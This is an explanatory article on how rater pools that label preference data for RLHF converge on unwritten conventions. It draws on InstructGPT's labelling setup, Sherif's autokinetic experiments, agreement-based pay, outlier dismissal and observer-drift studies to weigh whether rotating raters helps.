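# Rotating annotator pools in human feedback data

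## What is a rater pool, and what does it mean for one to converge?

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge what the chatbots write. In a typical task, a person sees a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to adjust the chatbot's behaviour. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

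Raters (research papers also call them annotators or labellers) are the people who label the data, and a rater pool is the set of raters who label for one project during one period. They follow a written guideline for what counts as a good answer. No guideline covers every case, so raters fill the gaps themselves, and a pool's members can come to do so in the same way. A convention is a way of judging that a pool shares but the guideline does not contain. Convergence is the process by which raters' judgements become more alike over time. Some convergence is just raters learning the job, so it is hard to tell when rotation, the planned replacement or reassignment of raters, would help.

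### From a pair of answers to a reward

Suppose a user asks, "My sourdough starter smells of nail varnish remover. Is it ruined?" Answer A correctly explains, in a short paragraph, that the starter is underfed and needs feeding more often. Answer B has six bullet points that blame contamination, advise the user to throw the starter away and add some storage tips. A rater who picks A produces one preference label, a record that the rater preferred A to B on this question.

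*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. Raters rank the outputs. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers more often. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the last two steps and train the chatbot directly on the preferences, but the chatbot still depends on what the raters preferred.

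Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the formula that connects a label to a score. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model $r$ learns by reducing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero means a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first answer, and a gap of 1.1 means about 75%. If raters disagree, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who prefer the first answer.

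Suppose a pool compares pairs of answers with identical content, one in bullets and one in prose. If the pool picks the bullets 75% of the time, a perfectly fitted reward model scores the bulleted answer $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.1 points, higher. If the taste spreads until the pool picks bullets 95% of the time, the gap rises to about 2.9 points. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. The formula gives the same gap whether the developer wanted the preference or the raters invented it.

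### InstructGPT's forty contractors

The formula comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human feedback and described in 2022. The model is old, but OpenAI documented its labelling unusually well. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

The researchers screened candidates before hiring them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' answers matched their own. The researchers also scored candidates' written responses to delicate prompts out of seven, and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. They made the final choice subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both flagging and rankings, and six out of seven for the writing. So the raters tended to agree with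 the researchers, at least on the screening items, before they labelled any training data. This kind of screening raises agreement without anyone changing their mind, so it shouldn't count as convergence.

Once hired, raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, so one rater's taste on one prompt could enter the training data 36 times over. Ouyang and colleagues report that the training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. (They also hired a separate group who produced no training data, to see how far the model's appeal extended beyond the original pool.)

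The chat room is the most important detail for conventions. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, amended them during the project, and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared channel, where an answer could reach the whole pool within minutes. Unless the researchers then copied an answer into the instructions, it remained only in the channel's history and in the memory of whoever had read it, and a newcomer with only the document would have judged the same case differently. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many answers they did or didn't copy.

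Coyne classes InstructGPT as an "extension" design, in which raters stand in for the designers on cases the designers have no time to judge. On that view, raters should follow the researchers' rulings wherever they appear. Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in its 2022 work. It let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. Yet Anthropic, like OpenAI, gave its raters a shared chat channel, in this case a Slack channel for hard cases. Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' independent judgement, though perhaps out of practical necessity.

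### How the work is organised now

Brokers now handle much of the work. bianet's article *Humans in the machine* describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which recruit professionals and place them on AI developers' projects. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows Katya, a former content marketer, through two Mercor projects. On the first, she joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Managers paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On the second, she had an induction call 45 minutes after signing the contract, and she graded conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

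According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current to 2026), a typical preference data contract might run for six weeks, with a batch of data each week. The early weeks go mostly to calibrating raters to the intended standard, and the developer can expect to discard more of the data from those batches. Six weeks gives a pool little time to develop habits, though the same people may well move from one contract to the next.

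Other pools last longer. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reposted an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI output for Google. GlobalLogic began in 2023 with 25 "super raters" and grew the team to almost 2,000, with small pods of specialists inside it. One of them had been there for almost two years. One worker said that in the standard task, she chose which of two sample responses to a prompt better fitted the guidelines. Other raters then judged the same case, and if the ratings differed, the raters held a "consensus meeting". Google says these ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, a convention in this pool would distort Google's measurements of its products more than the products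 themselves.

These accounts describe plenty of turnover. GlobalLogic's 2025 layoffs cut its raters of all grades to roughly 1,500, and one of bianet's interviewees saw her project's workforce triple soon after she joined. None of this counts as rotation, because nobody planned it to replace or reassign raters.

OpenAI's 2022 account of its data collection covers vendors, screening, instructions and demographics, but includes no rotation schedule for preference raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 and the work that followed it. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. These omissions don't prove that no developer has published a schedule, and they are even weaker evidence about what companies do in private.

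Machines now do part of the human raters' job. In AI feedback, for example, a language model does the ranking. Coyne notes that early studies found it about as good as human feedback or better on benchmarks, and much cheaper. Lambert says many teams new to RLHF use no human data, but that nobody outside the leading developers knows what mix of human and AI preferences goes into the latest models.

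The other replacement is an automatic check, a program that can test whether code runs, whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution, or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. People still supply material for such tasks. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe's essay on the labelling platform Outlier, describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems with a single final answer and marked the first wrong line in the model's reasoning. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each problem. But a pool's tastes have little influence on whether the final answer is judged right.

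Advertising copy and financial analysis have no test of that kind, so AI companies pay professionals to write one. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports that Mercor's experts grade responses with a rubric that they create after consulting other experts in their field. A shared taste could then enter when the experts write the rubric. If they all favour a certain style, it becomes a written criterion, which outsiders can at least read and dispute.

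Direct human judgement is still used, however. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that OpenAI uses human "AI trainers" to rate its systems. Conventions can form most easily in work like Katya's second project, where raters score tone.

### Three ways for agreement to rise

Agreement is how often two raters give the same judgement on the same item. If a developer finds that it has risen over two months, there are at least three possible explanations.

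The raters may have learned the written guideline. In its published instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI asked raters not to favour "overly long or rambling answers". A new rater who has skimmed the document might still reward length because she feels a longer answer shows more effort. After a week of corrections she marks padding down, and so does everyone else. Agreement has gone up because the raters now do what the developer asked.

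Or they may have become more accurate. In the sourdough example, contamination sounds plausible, and in the first week half the pool might believe it and choose answer B. Later the raters get into the habit of looking things up, and most choose A. The guideline hasn't changed, and the raters understood it from the start, but they now know more about sourdough.

Finally, raters may converge on a convention. For example, two answers may give the same correct facts, one in prose and one in bullets. OpenAI's printed instructions have no rule about bullets and tell raters to use their best judgement on difficult trade-offs. If the pool splits evenly at first, two raters picked at random agree on such pairs 50% of the time. If raters then come to believe that bulleted answers are more thorough, and each picks them nine times in ten, two raters agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), even though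 the content of the answers hasn't changed.

A convention isn't necessarily bad. If users prefer bullets, for example, the convention is useful, and the developer could make it policy by adding a line to the guideline, without changing any labels. The problem is that the developer never chose the convention and may not know that the reward model now scores bulleted responses higher.

Raters can also agree without having converged, if they already shared a preference when they joined the pool. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that commonly affect preference data. If every rater arrives with a liking for bullets, agreement is high on the first day. Rotation wouldn't remove that preference, since the replacements would share it. Rotation could only help with habits that raters pick up inside the pool.

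### Is this groupthink?

The term "groupthink" only partly describes a pool whose raters have talked each other into a shared view. The American psychologist Irving Janis made the term famous in the early 1970s with a study of foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He used it more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to describe a cohesive group that has to reach a decision together. Its members value unanimity so highly that they keep their doubts to themselves and stop weighing the alternatives properly.

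Most raters, by contrast, judge separate items on separate screens, and many hardly know their colleagues. The bianet interviewee found her induction isolating, and GlobalLogic's raters complained of working in silos. They have no single decision to reach and often no group to be loyal to. A rater can adopt the bullet convention because of one remark in a chat channel, or because pay and removal rules favour people who match their colleagues, without ever having a doubt to suppress.

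The consensus meeting comes closer to what Janis described, because raters there have to agree on an answer. The GlobalLogic worker said that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers," though this is one worker's account of one contractor. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Bansal, more mildly, that people with more cultural capital or more motivation can sway the group. Bansal also reports researchers' view that working together can improve accuracy. The resemblance to Janis is still loose, because his advisers held back out of attachment to the group, while the rater in that meeting gave way to a pushier colleague whom she may not have liked.

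## Why do stable groups of raters drift toward shared norms?

A pool of raters can converge on shared norms without bullying or meetings. This can happen in at least five ways, and replacing members helps with some of them far more than others. Most of the evidence comes from a 1930s perception laboratory, experiments with online crowdworkers, and descriptions of how annotation projects run, and very little comes from people who label preferences for a living.

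### Guessing how far a light moved

A small stationary light in a completely dark room seems to wander, an illusion called the autokinetic effect. The eye has nothing nearby to compare the light with, so someone asked how far it moved can't check their answer. Muzafer Sherif used the effect in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935) to study how people make judgments without a standard.

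He first tested nineteen students alone, each sitting five metres from the light and giving 100 estimates. Each student settled into a personal range, but the ranges differed widely. One student's median was 0.36 inches and another's was 9.62. When four students did three sessions within a week, their medians hardly changed (one student's were 1.66, 1.9 and 1.61 inches).

Then Sherif put 40 students who didn't know each other into groups of two or three. They sat side by side in the dark and called out their estimates in any order, and nobody told them to agree. In half the groups, each student had one solo session followed by three group sessions. The other half had the three group sessions first and the solo session last, so no student was tested alone both before and after the group sessions.

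The table gives the average gap, in inches, between the two members' medians in the two-person groups. The averages are calculated from the gaps Sherif printed for each pair, and each row covers only four pairs.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began alone | 4.38 (alone) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Began together | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.45 (alone) |

Students who began alone gave judgments more than four inches apart, and most of that gap disappeared as soon as they sat together. Students who began together agreed almost perfectly from the first session. When they later judged alone, their judgments were still only about half an inch apart, so they had kept the group's standard.

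Only about a quarter of the students said the others had influenced them. If raters are anything like them, a developer won't learn much by asking a pool whether its members influence each other. A whole group's estimates can also change quickly. In one group of three, all the students mostly reported no movement in the first session, which Sherif attributed to the influence of one member, a fraternity president. Before the second session, the experimenter told them to keep still. Each student's most common estimate then jumped to four inches and stayed there, even when they judged alone.

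A pool of raters should converge most on tone, formatting and how much detail is enough, because these, unlike sums, have no clear right answer. *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976) compares Sherif's experiments, in which students estimated how far a point of light seemed to move in a dark room, with Solomon Asch's, in which people matched the lengths of lines and could see the right answer. Only about 37% of judgements in Asch's experiments showed any influence, even when everyone else in the room deliberately gave the same wrong answer. The comparison with raters is limited, since Sherif's students had no guideline and heard every estimate, while most raters see a colleague's judgement only occasionally.

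Whether replacing members reduces this drift depends on what the newcomers do first. Sherif's students kept more of their own standard if they had formed it before they met the group. A new rater who labels alone from the written guideline for a week or two should therefore judge more independently than one who joins the chat channel on the first morning and can pick up the remaining members' habits there. Reassigning experienced raters is riskier, because they may take the old norm to the new team.

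### Rulings that never reach the guideline

Ambiguity also makes raters ask questions, and the answers can spread to cases they weren't meant for. Suppose a user wants a 200-word summary. Answer A is excellent but 260 words long, and answer B is dull but within the limit. A rater asks about it in the chat channel, and a researcher replies that A is fine because it's only slightly over. A week later, another rater quotes that reply to defend a 320-word answer. Someone else then applies it to an answer that gives five examples when the user asked for three. After a month, the pool treats any limit in a prompt as a suggestion, although nobody has changed the guideline.

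A ruling on one case becomes a rule for the next, as in case law. The channel that OpenAI's researchers used for InstructGPT made this possible, and so does adjudication, in which a senior rater or a discussion settles a disputed label. In *ReportLogic* (2026), which compares research reports written by AI, three annotators judged each item, and an expert re-examined the items on which they split three ways or disagreed in substance. A setup like this gives one person the final decision on the cases that the guideline leaves open. Raters who see her decisions can learn to predict them, and her taste goes into the final labels even if they don't see them.

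The case-law account is an inference from how projects operate, because nobody seems to have tracked whether a single ruling spreads through a pool. The closest evidence comes from a review of 346 papers on data annotation, *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026). *The Consensus Trap* describes a "documentation debt" in which workers make judgement calls, such as what to do with a near-miss, that projects never record. This supports the claim that rulings stay unwritten, but it doesn't show that other raters follow them.

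Banning discussion would be a poor response. Munir and colleagues also cite work on hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement can reach 71% and local experts have to discuss a case before they can settle it.

Replacing raters removes the precedents they remembered. But the channel's history stays, and the adjudicator usually does too. If she stays, the new raters will bring her the same hard cases and get the same answers. To weaken this mechanism, a developer would have to rotate adjudicators too. Copying the rulings into the guideline is probably cheaper, and it also lets the developer remove the ones it dislikes.

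### Getting paid to match

Suppose a rater compares A and B and is 60% confident that A is the better answer under the guideline. She also knows her colleagues' habits, and she expects 80% of them to choose B. (Their preference might be a reason to doubt herself, but assume that the 60% already takes it into account.)

If the platform pays the rater for being right, she should choose A, which is right 60% of the time. If it pays her for matching a randomly chosen colleague, she should choose B, which matches 80% of the time, compared with 20% for A. If she has to match the majority of five colleagues who choose independently, B matches about 94% of the time. An agreement bonus therefore pays her to choose B even though she thinks A is more likely to be right.

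Mixing in some gold items, which have a pre-set answer, doesn't necessarily fix this. Let $w$ be the share of her score that depends on matching a random colleague, and let the rest depend on being right. Choosing A scores $0.2w + 0.6(1-w)$ on average, and choosing B scores $0.8w + 0.4(1-w)$. B scores higher whenever $w$ is above 0.25. If her colleagues all reason the same way, the whole pool can choose B even though every member privately leans towards A.

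Some evidence suggests that workers respond to this kind of pressure. Munir and colleagues describe workers, particularly in the Global South, who fear non-payment and so suppress their own view and guess "what the requester wants". The requester is the client, but when the client measures agreement, guessing what the client wants is much the same as guessing what colleagues will answer.

Experiments on pay itself have had mixed results. In *What Will Others Choose?* (2013), Rao, Huang and Fu showed crowdworkers five photographs taken inside a building and asked them to mark on a floor plan where the camera had stood. They told one group that pay depended on being close to the true spot, and the other that it depended on being close to most other workers' answers. After the researchers removed unusable entries, the groups had 41 and 43 workers. The workers who tried to match the majority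 clustered more tightly, as expected, but were also more accurate on all five photographs.

That is strong evidence against any claim that paying for agreement always damages labels. A likely explanation is that the true location was also the best guess about where others would put the pin, so workers who wanted to match had a reason to look harder. The workers also did the task only once and never saw each other's answers, so they couldn't learn local habits.

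Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested a setting closer to a long-running pool. Their participants played a repeated game under peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, whereas most players without such a scheme consistently told the truth. Results seem to depend a good deal on the payment rule. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed one that removes the bonus for consensus.

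Some items in a preference pool are like the floor plan, but many are more like a coordination game. Rotation would help a little, because a newcomer who doesn't know that the pool likes B can't cater to it. She has to fall back on a more general guess about what people like, perhaps that they prefer the longer answer. But this pay rule gives her a strong reason to find out what her colleagues choose, since she earns more once she does. The developer would do better to change the rule than to rotate raters.

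### Seven out of ten

Managers can also make a pool more uniform without anyone changing their mind, by dismissing the people who disagree. OpenAI's screening of candidates works the same way.

Suppose ten raters face the earlier choice between bullets and prose. Seven always pick bullets and three always pick prose. Each month the manager dismisses the rater who agrees least with the others.

| Raters left | Chance that two raters agree | How often a prose-lover matches a colleague | Labels that favour bullets |
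|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 22% | 70% |
| 9 | 61% | 13% | 78% |
| 8 | 75% | 0% | 88% |
| 7 | 100% | none left | 100% |

Each time a rater who prefers prose is dismissed, the others who prefer it look worse because they have one fewer person to agree with. By the third month, the last of them agrees with nobody and looks incompetent, although she judges the same way she did on her first day. Under the reward formula from InstructGPT, the bonus for bullets rises from about 0.8 points with the full pool to about 1.9 when eight raters remain.

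Managers have good reason to remove outliers, since low agreement can be a sign of random clicking. But the agreement score alone can't distinguish someone who clicks at random from a careful dissenter. The damage depends on how many people are removed. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team could exclude annotators for failed attention checks or for low agreement with others, and it excluded one of 47. Restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. This suggests that one small exclusion does little harm, but it doesn't show what happens when a pool loses its lowest scorers every month for a year.

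Munir and colleagues argue that the usual agreement statistics encourage projects to drop more divergent annotators or their labels, because doing so raises the score. They also cite an experiment on toxic comments in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of the classifications. For preference data, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares choosing annotators to sampling for a survey, and warns that a narrow or opaque selection can amplify bias in the resulting models.

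Rotation can undo this, but only if the dismissals stop. If the manager replaces four of the seven raters who prefer bullets with recruits from the original population, one of the four will probably prefer prose. Under the old rule, the manager would dismiss her first. Screening causes the same problem, because new recruits who have to match the existing pool's answers before they start will resemble the people they replace.

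### The same inputs for everyone

Raters who have never met can still drift in the same direction if something affects them all, such as reading the same model's prose all day, using the same labelling tool, or working to the same deadlines. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that shared stress could also shift preferences this way, but this is still a hypothesis. The best evidence for a shared influence concerns AI assistants.

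In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions, and chose which themes from a fixed list applied. Five people labelled each excerpt separately. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by a 2023 version of GPT-4, either as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted on the form.

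The researchers checked how many of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose. Without suggestions, at least three of the five workers chose 40% of them. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. All five workers chose the same label as GPT-4 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted the label. Workers applied one theme, that people based their decisions on data, to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 when the suggestions appeared as text.

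Judged by agreement alone, the assistant appeared to improve the work, and the workers reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. But they weren't faster, and they did no better or worse on questions that checked basic understanding. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4 itself, its average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, because the labels had moved closer to the model's answers while the model stayed the same.

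The experiment involved labelling themes rather than choosing between two responses, and its model was far weaker than today's. A good assistant may simply be right more often. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which does concern preference labels, found that people working with a language model did better than people working alone, mainly on objective items where a model with tools can check the facts. Some of the extra agreement therefore comes from raters learning. The worry is that on items with nothing to check, a rater who accepts a plausible suggestion is only adopting the model's preferences.

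Developers may not know how many of their raters use an AI assistant. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, said they used language models for open-ended questions. The figure for preference labels may well be lower, because picking A or B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, but raters who must explain their choices in writing face the same temptation to use a model.

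Replacing raters doesn't reduce the influence of a suggestion that appears on everyone's screen, because new raters see it too. It could help with slower effects, such as a model's style coming to feel normal after months of reading its output, if that happens, because new raters have read less of it. This is a guess, and it becomes less plausible as more new raters arrive having used chatbots for years.

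### One rater working alone

A rater's standard can also move when she works alone. Suppose she marks answers down for padding. In the first month, the model answers yes-or-no questions with five paragraphs, and she calls only those answers padded. By the third month, the developer has trained most of that out of the model, and two unnecessary sentences now look like padding to her. The examples she has seen have changed what she means by "padding", and she may not have noticed.

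Sherif's solo sessions are mixed evidence that a rater's standard shifts with the material. Several students said they had judged each movement by comparing it with the previous ones, and a standard based on such comparisons would shift if the material did. Their standards stayed the same for a week, but the light was identical every time, whereas a rater's material changes with each new version of the model.

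A developer can check for this drift by having raters relabel old items. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) had 15 annotators label preferences and redo 10% of their examples after a week. A week is long enough to reveal careless raters, but probably too short to detect a definition that changes gradually over three months.

Unlike the five mechanisms above, solitary drift should tend to lower agreement, because raters who drift separately are likely to drift in different directions. This gives the developer a chance of noticing. Replacing a rater also works better, because a solitary rater has nobody to pass her standard to and her successor starts from the guideline, though the successor then begins to drift too. Agreement can stay high, however, if everyone in the pool labels the same sequence of outputs. If the model gets less wordy from month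 to month, for example, each rater may become stricter about padding by about the same amount.

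## Has this convergence been observed in working raters?

Psychologists observed this convergence in the 1970s among students who recorded children's behaviour from videotape. Observers who worked together agreed with each other more than with equally trained observers from other teams. Behavioural researchers call this consensual observer drift. The members of a team change how they apply a written code, but they change together, so their agreement stays high. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for people who label preferences for AI developers. The closest studies of AI annotation mostly show a different problem, in which individual raters are inconsistent or lose concentration.

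### Partners and strangers

A researcher testing whether a new classroom routine reduces disruption needs an observer to count the disruptions. The observer follows a written code, which serves the same purpose as a rater's guideline and leaves similar gaps. One widely used code had nine categories, such as leaving one's chair, making a noise and touching other people's property. Some of its rules were precise, such as counting gum chewing as playing only if the child touched the gum, but the observer still had to decide whether a cough was automatic or deliberate.

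Wildman (about 1974), in *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, taught this code to sixteen students in eight pairs. For four pairs, a trainer answered questions and gave the students her own ratings as the standard. The other four pairs had to work out the code between them, while the trainer sat in the room but refused to answer questions about it. After seven hour-long sessions, all the students rated the same six tapes of nursery-school children. Wildman compared each student with her partner on some stretches of tape and with a student from another pair on others.

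On average, partners agreed 70% of the time and students from different pairs agreed 62% of the time, excluding intervals in which neither student recorded any disruption. Wildman had assigned the pairs at random within each training group, so partners had no reason to start out more alike than students from different pairs. The students could also discuss the categories as a group during training, which should have helped them settle on one interpretation. Wildman concluded that they had adapted to their partners anyway.

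The gap is modest and comes from sixteen students over about ten days. It also doesn't show when the partners became alike. Agreement rose from 61% in the first two sessions to 69% in the last two, although Wildman had predicted a fall. If partners had been growing closer to each other and further from everyone else, their advantage over strangers should also have widened, but it didn't change significantly. Wildman thought the students were still learning the code. Partners most likely settled on a shared interpretation during training and kept it, much as Sherif's students did when they began together, though a study this small could easily miss a gradual change.

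The two kinds of training produced the same average agreement, 66%. But when scoring the same tapes, the students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour than the students who had taught themselves. If a school had used the trainer-taught students before introducing a new routine and the self-taught students afterwards, the routine would have appeared to calm the children down even if it did nothing.

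Other researchers found similar differences between groups. Wildman quotes a 1973 chapter by O'Leary and Kent, who judged the differences large enough "to distort treatment effects". The differences were also unstable, so a researcher couldn't measure one group's leniency once and subtract it from all later ratings. Members of each group could still agree closely with each other, so a high agreement score within a group didn't rule out a difference between groups.

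The most worrying result for a rater pool may be one that Wildman relays from Romanczyk and colleagues (1973). Observers agreed much more closely with the person checking their work when they knew who that person was. They seemed to know how each checker interpreted certain categories and to switch their own interpretations to match. A preference rater who has learned an adjudicator's tastes could do the same. The adjudicator would then see high agreement but learn little about how the pool labels when someone else is checking.

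High agreement between partners can also come from cheating. An observer might copy her partner's sheet or change her own record to match before handing it in. A researcher could distinguish this from a real shift in standards by separating the partners. If an observer had only been copying, she and her partner would have no shared standard and their agreement should fall at once, whereas an observer whose standard has really shifted will keep applying it alone, as Sherif's students did.

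Another explanation is that people try harder when they know someone is checking. Wildman's students agreed 68% of the time when she announced a check and 64% when she didn't. That difference is about half the difference between partners and strangers, and it doesn't come from shared habits.

### When the checking stops

Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, studied how being checked affected observers who worked alone. They paid eighteen students $1.50 an hour to code videotapes of mothers and children, one session a day for twelve days. They compared the students' coding with a fixed standard, which two experimenters had set beforehand by replaying every segment until they agreed on how to code it.

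Each student trained until she matched the standard at least 70% of the time two days in a row. Her trainer then told her she was collecting real data, on segments that nobody else would code. But the standard covered these segments too, so Taplin and Reid could keep scoring her without her knowledge.

Average agreement with the standard was 81% on the last day of training and 65% the next day. Over the remaining six sessions, it ranged from 57% to 71%. Taplin and Reid describe this as an abrupt fall followed by a fairly stable level, so their term "observer drift" is slightly misleading. A convention passed by word of mouth should take longer than one night to spread through a pool.

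Some of the fall may have had little to do with effort. Training ended after two good days, and some of those days were probably lucky, so agreement would be lower on a typical day afterwards. The students also stopped getting feedback when training ended. And agreement was lower on segments with more varied behaviour (the correlation was −0.52), so a student could have passed training on easy material and then met something harder. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Taplin and Reid cite an earlier experiment by Reid, in which agreement fell by 25 percentage points among observers who had a median of six hours' training and used a 33-category code. They also cite Romanczyk and colleagues, who found an even larger fall among observers who had at least three months' experience and used a nine-category code.

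The students received different instructions about checks. A third of them expected none. Another third expected someone to check a random fifth of their sheets after the study ended. The rest knew that there would be checks on certain days, and that they would have to write "to be checked" on their sheets for those days.

All three groups got worse after training, by amounts that didn't differ significantly. The students with announced checks did better on check days than on the days before and after. The other students didn't do better on those days, so the tapes probably weren't just easier. The threat of a random check did little, perhaps because it lay in the future and carried no obvious penalty. But with six students in each group, Taplin and Reid could have missed a moderate benefit.

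These students had no colleagues to converge with, so their results aren't evidence of convergence. The results matter for rater pools because they show how much a check can overstate people's usual performance when they know they are being checked. If raters can recognise gold items, for example, they may label those items better than ordinary ones, just as the students scored better on check days.

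Taplin and Reid also found that a trainer can affect a whole group. A professor trained a third of the students, and two graduate students trained the rest. The professor's group did worse throughout. Taplin and Reid suggest that the professor, who had run the first study of observer drift, somehow let the students know that their reliability was expected to fall. That's a guess, based on only one professor and six students, but if it's right, the group learned something from its trainer that wasn't in any manual.

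### What the observers' supervisors could do

In 1977 the psychologist Alan Kazdin reviewed what can make agreement scores misleading, including drift, complicated codes, and observers' expectations and awareness of being checked. *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, Behaviorist Book Club's short summary of his review for practitioners, lists blind coding, simple definitions, and booster training as the remedies.

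In blind coding, observers aren't told what result the researcher hopes for. This addresses bias from expectations, but two partners who don't know the hypothesis can still develop a private rule about coughing. Simple definitions should help more, because they leave partners less to settle between themselves. Booster training can bring observers back to the written code, as long as the trainer's own interpretation of it hasn't changed.

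Taplin and Reid proposed training observers well past the required level, so that they would still be good enough after the usual decline. This addresses lapses in performance but wouldn't help with convergence, and longer group training might even give people more time to adopt each other's habits.

Wildman's advice was to have observers take their questions to one trainer instead of asking each other. This works well if the trainer knows what the client wants, as with InstructGPT, where OpenAI's own researchers answered the raters' questions. If the trainer is a senior rater with her own unwritten preferences, the raters adopt those preferences in place of the many small conventions they would have formed among themselves. This makes the pool more uniform, which may be what the developer needs, but the labels could end up further from the guideline than before.

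Wildman's results give some reason to think that reshuffling the pairs would help, though she didn't propose it. A student who worked with a different partner each day would have less opportunity to learn any one person's habits. But reshuffling might also spread the most persuasive student's habits to everyone. Her experiment can't show which effect would be larger, because every student kept the same partner.

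### Two groups of annotators over a year

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of professional annotators at IBM for about a year. The seven internal annotators could message the researchers, join video calls with them and get immediate answers. The 40 external annotators worked for another company, and every question and answer went through an intermediary.

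Both groups wrote test conversations for chatbots that look up documents before answering. An annotator asked a question, checked the passages the system found, searched for better ones and corrected the answer. Good conversations were difficult for the system, so they needed many searches and corrections. After a pilot, the researchers told both groups that their conversations were too easy.

| Average per conversation | Pilot, external | Pilot, internal | Main task, external | Main task, internal |
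|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Corrected answers | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Searches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The groups began almost level and ended far apart, roughly as two pools with separate conventions would. But the researchers had asked for harder conversations, so the internal group was mainly following that instruction, with better access to the people who gave it. The internal annotators were also generally older and had more annotation experience, and IBM paid them by the hour, while the external annotators earned money only for conversations that passed.

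The internal annotators later reviewed both groups' conversations, accepting 87% of their own group's and 69% of the external group's, even though the external company had already rejected 309 of its first 800. If the internal annotators had developed a shared taste, their preference for conversations that matched it would explain some of the 18-point gap. Taste is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the internal conversations also did better on the counts in the table. A review by people from neither group would have helped to separate taste from quality.

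The best hint of convergence is in a survey that the researchers ran near the end, which asked annotators how much the quality of their work would suffer without each of eight software features. The internal annotators' answers varied less than the external annotators' on seven of the eight. All seven internal annotators also gave the expected order of steps for writing a conversation, while some external annotators didn't. The internal group may have grown alike, but the survey took place only once, and they may already have been alike when IBM hired them, since six of the seven were women aged 60 or over.

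When internal annotators raised a problem, Rosenthal and colleagues used it to improve the guidelines and training videos for the external group, who often turned out to be having the same trouble. This practice limits private rulings because it shares answers that might otherwise have stayed in one group's chat history.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters can share a standard only if each of them has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for evidence that raters in two public datasets have stable preferences, and often didn't find it. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is, also out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of very similar items, and counted a pair as conflicting if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

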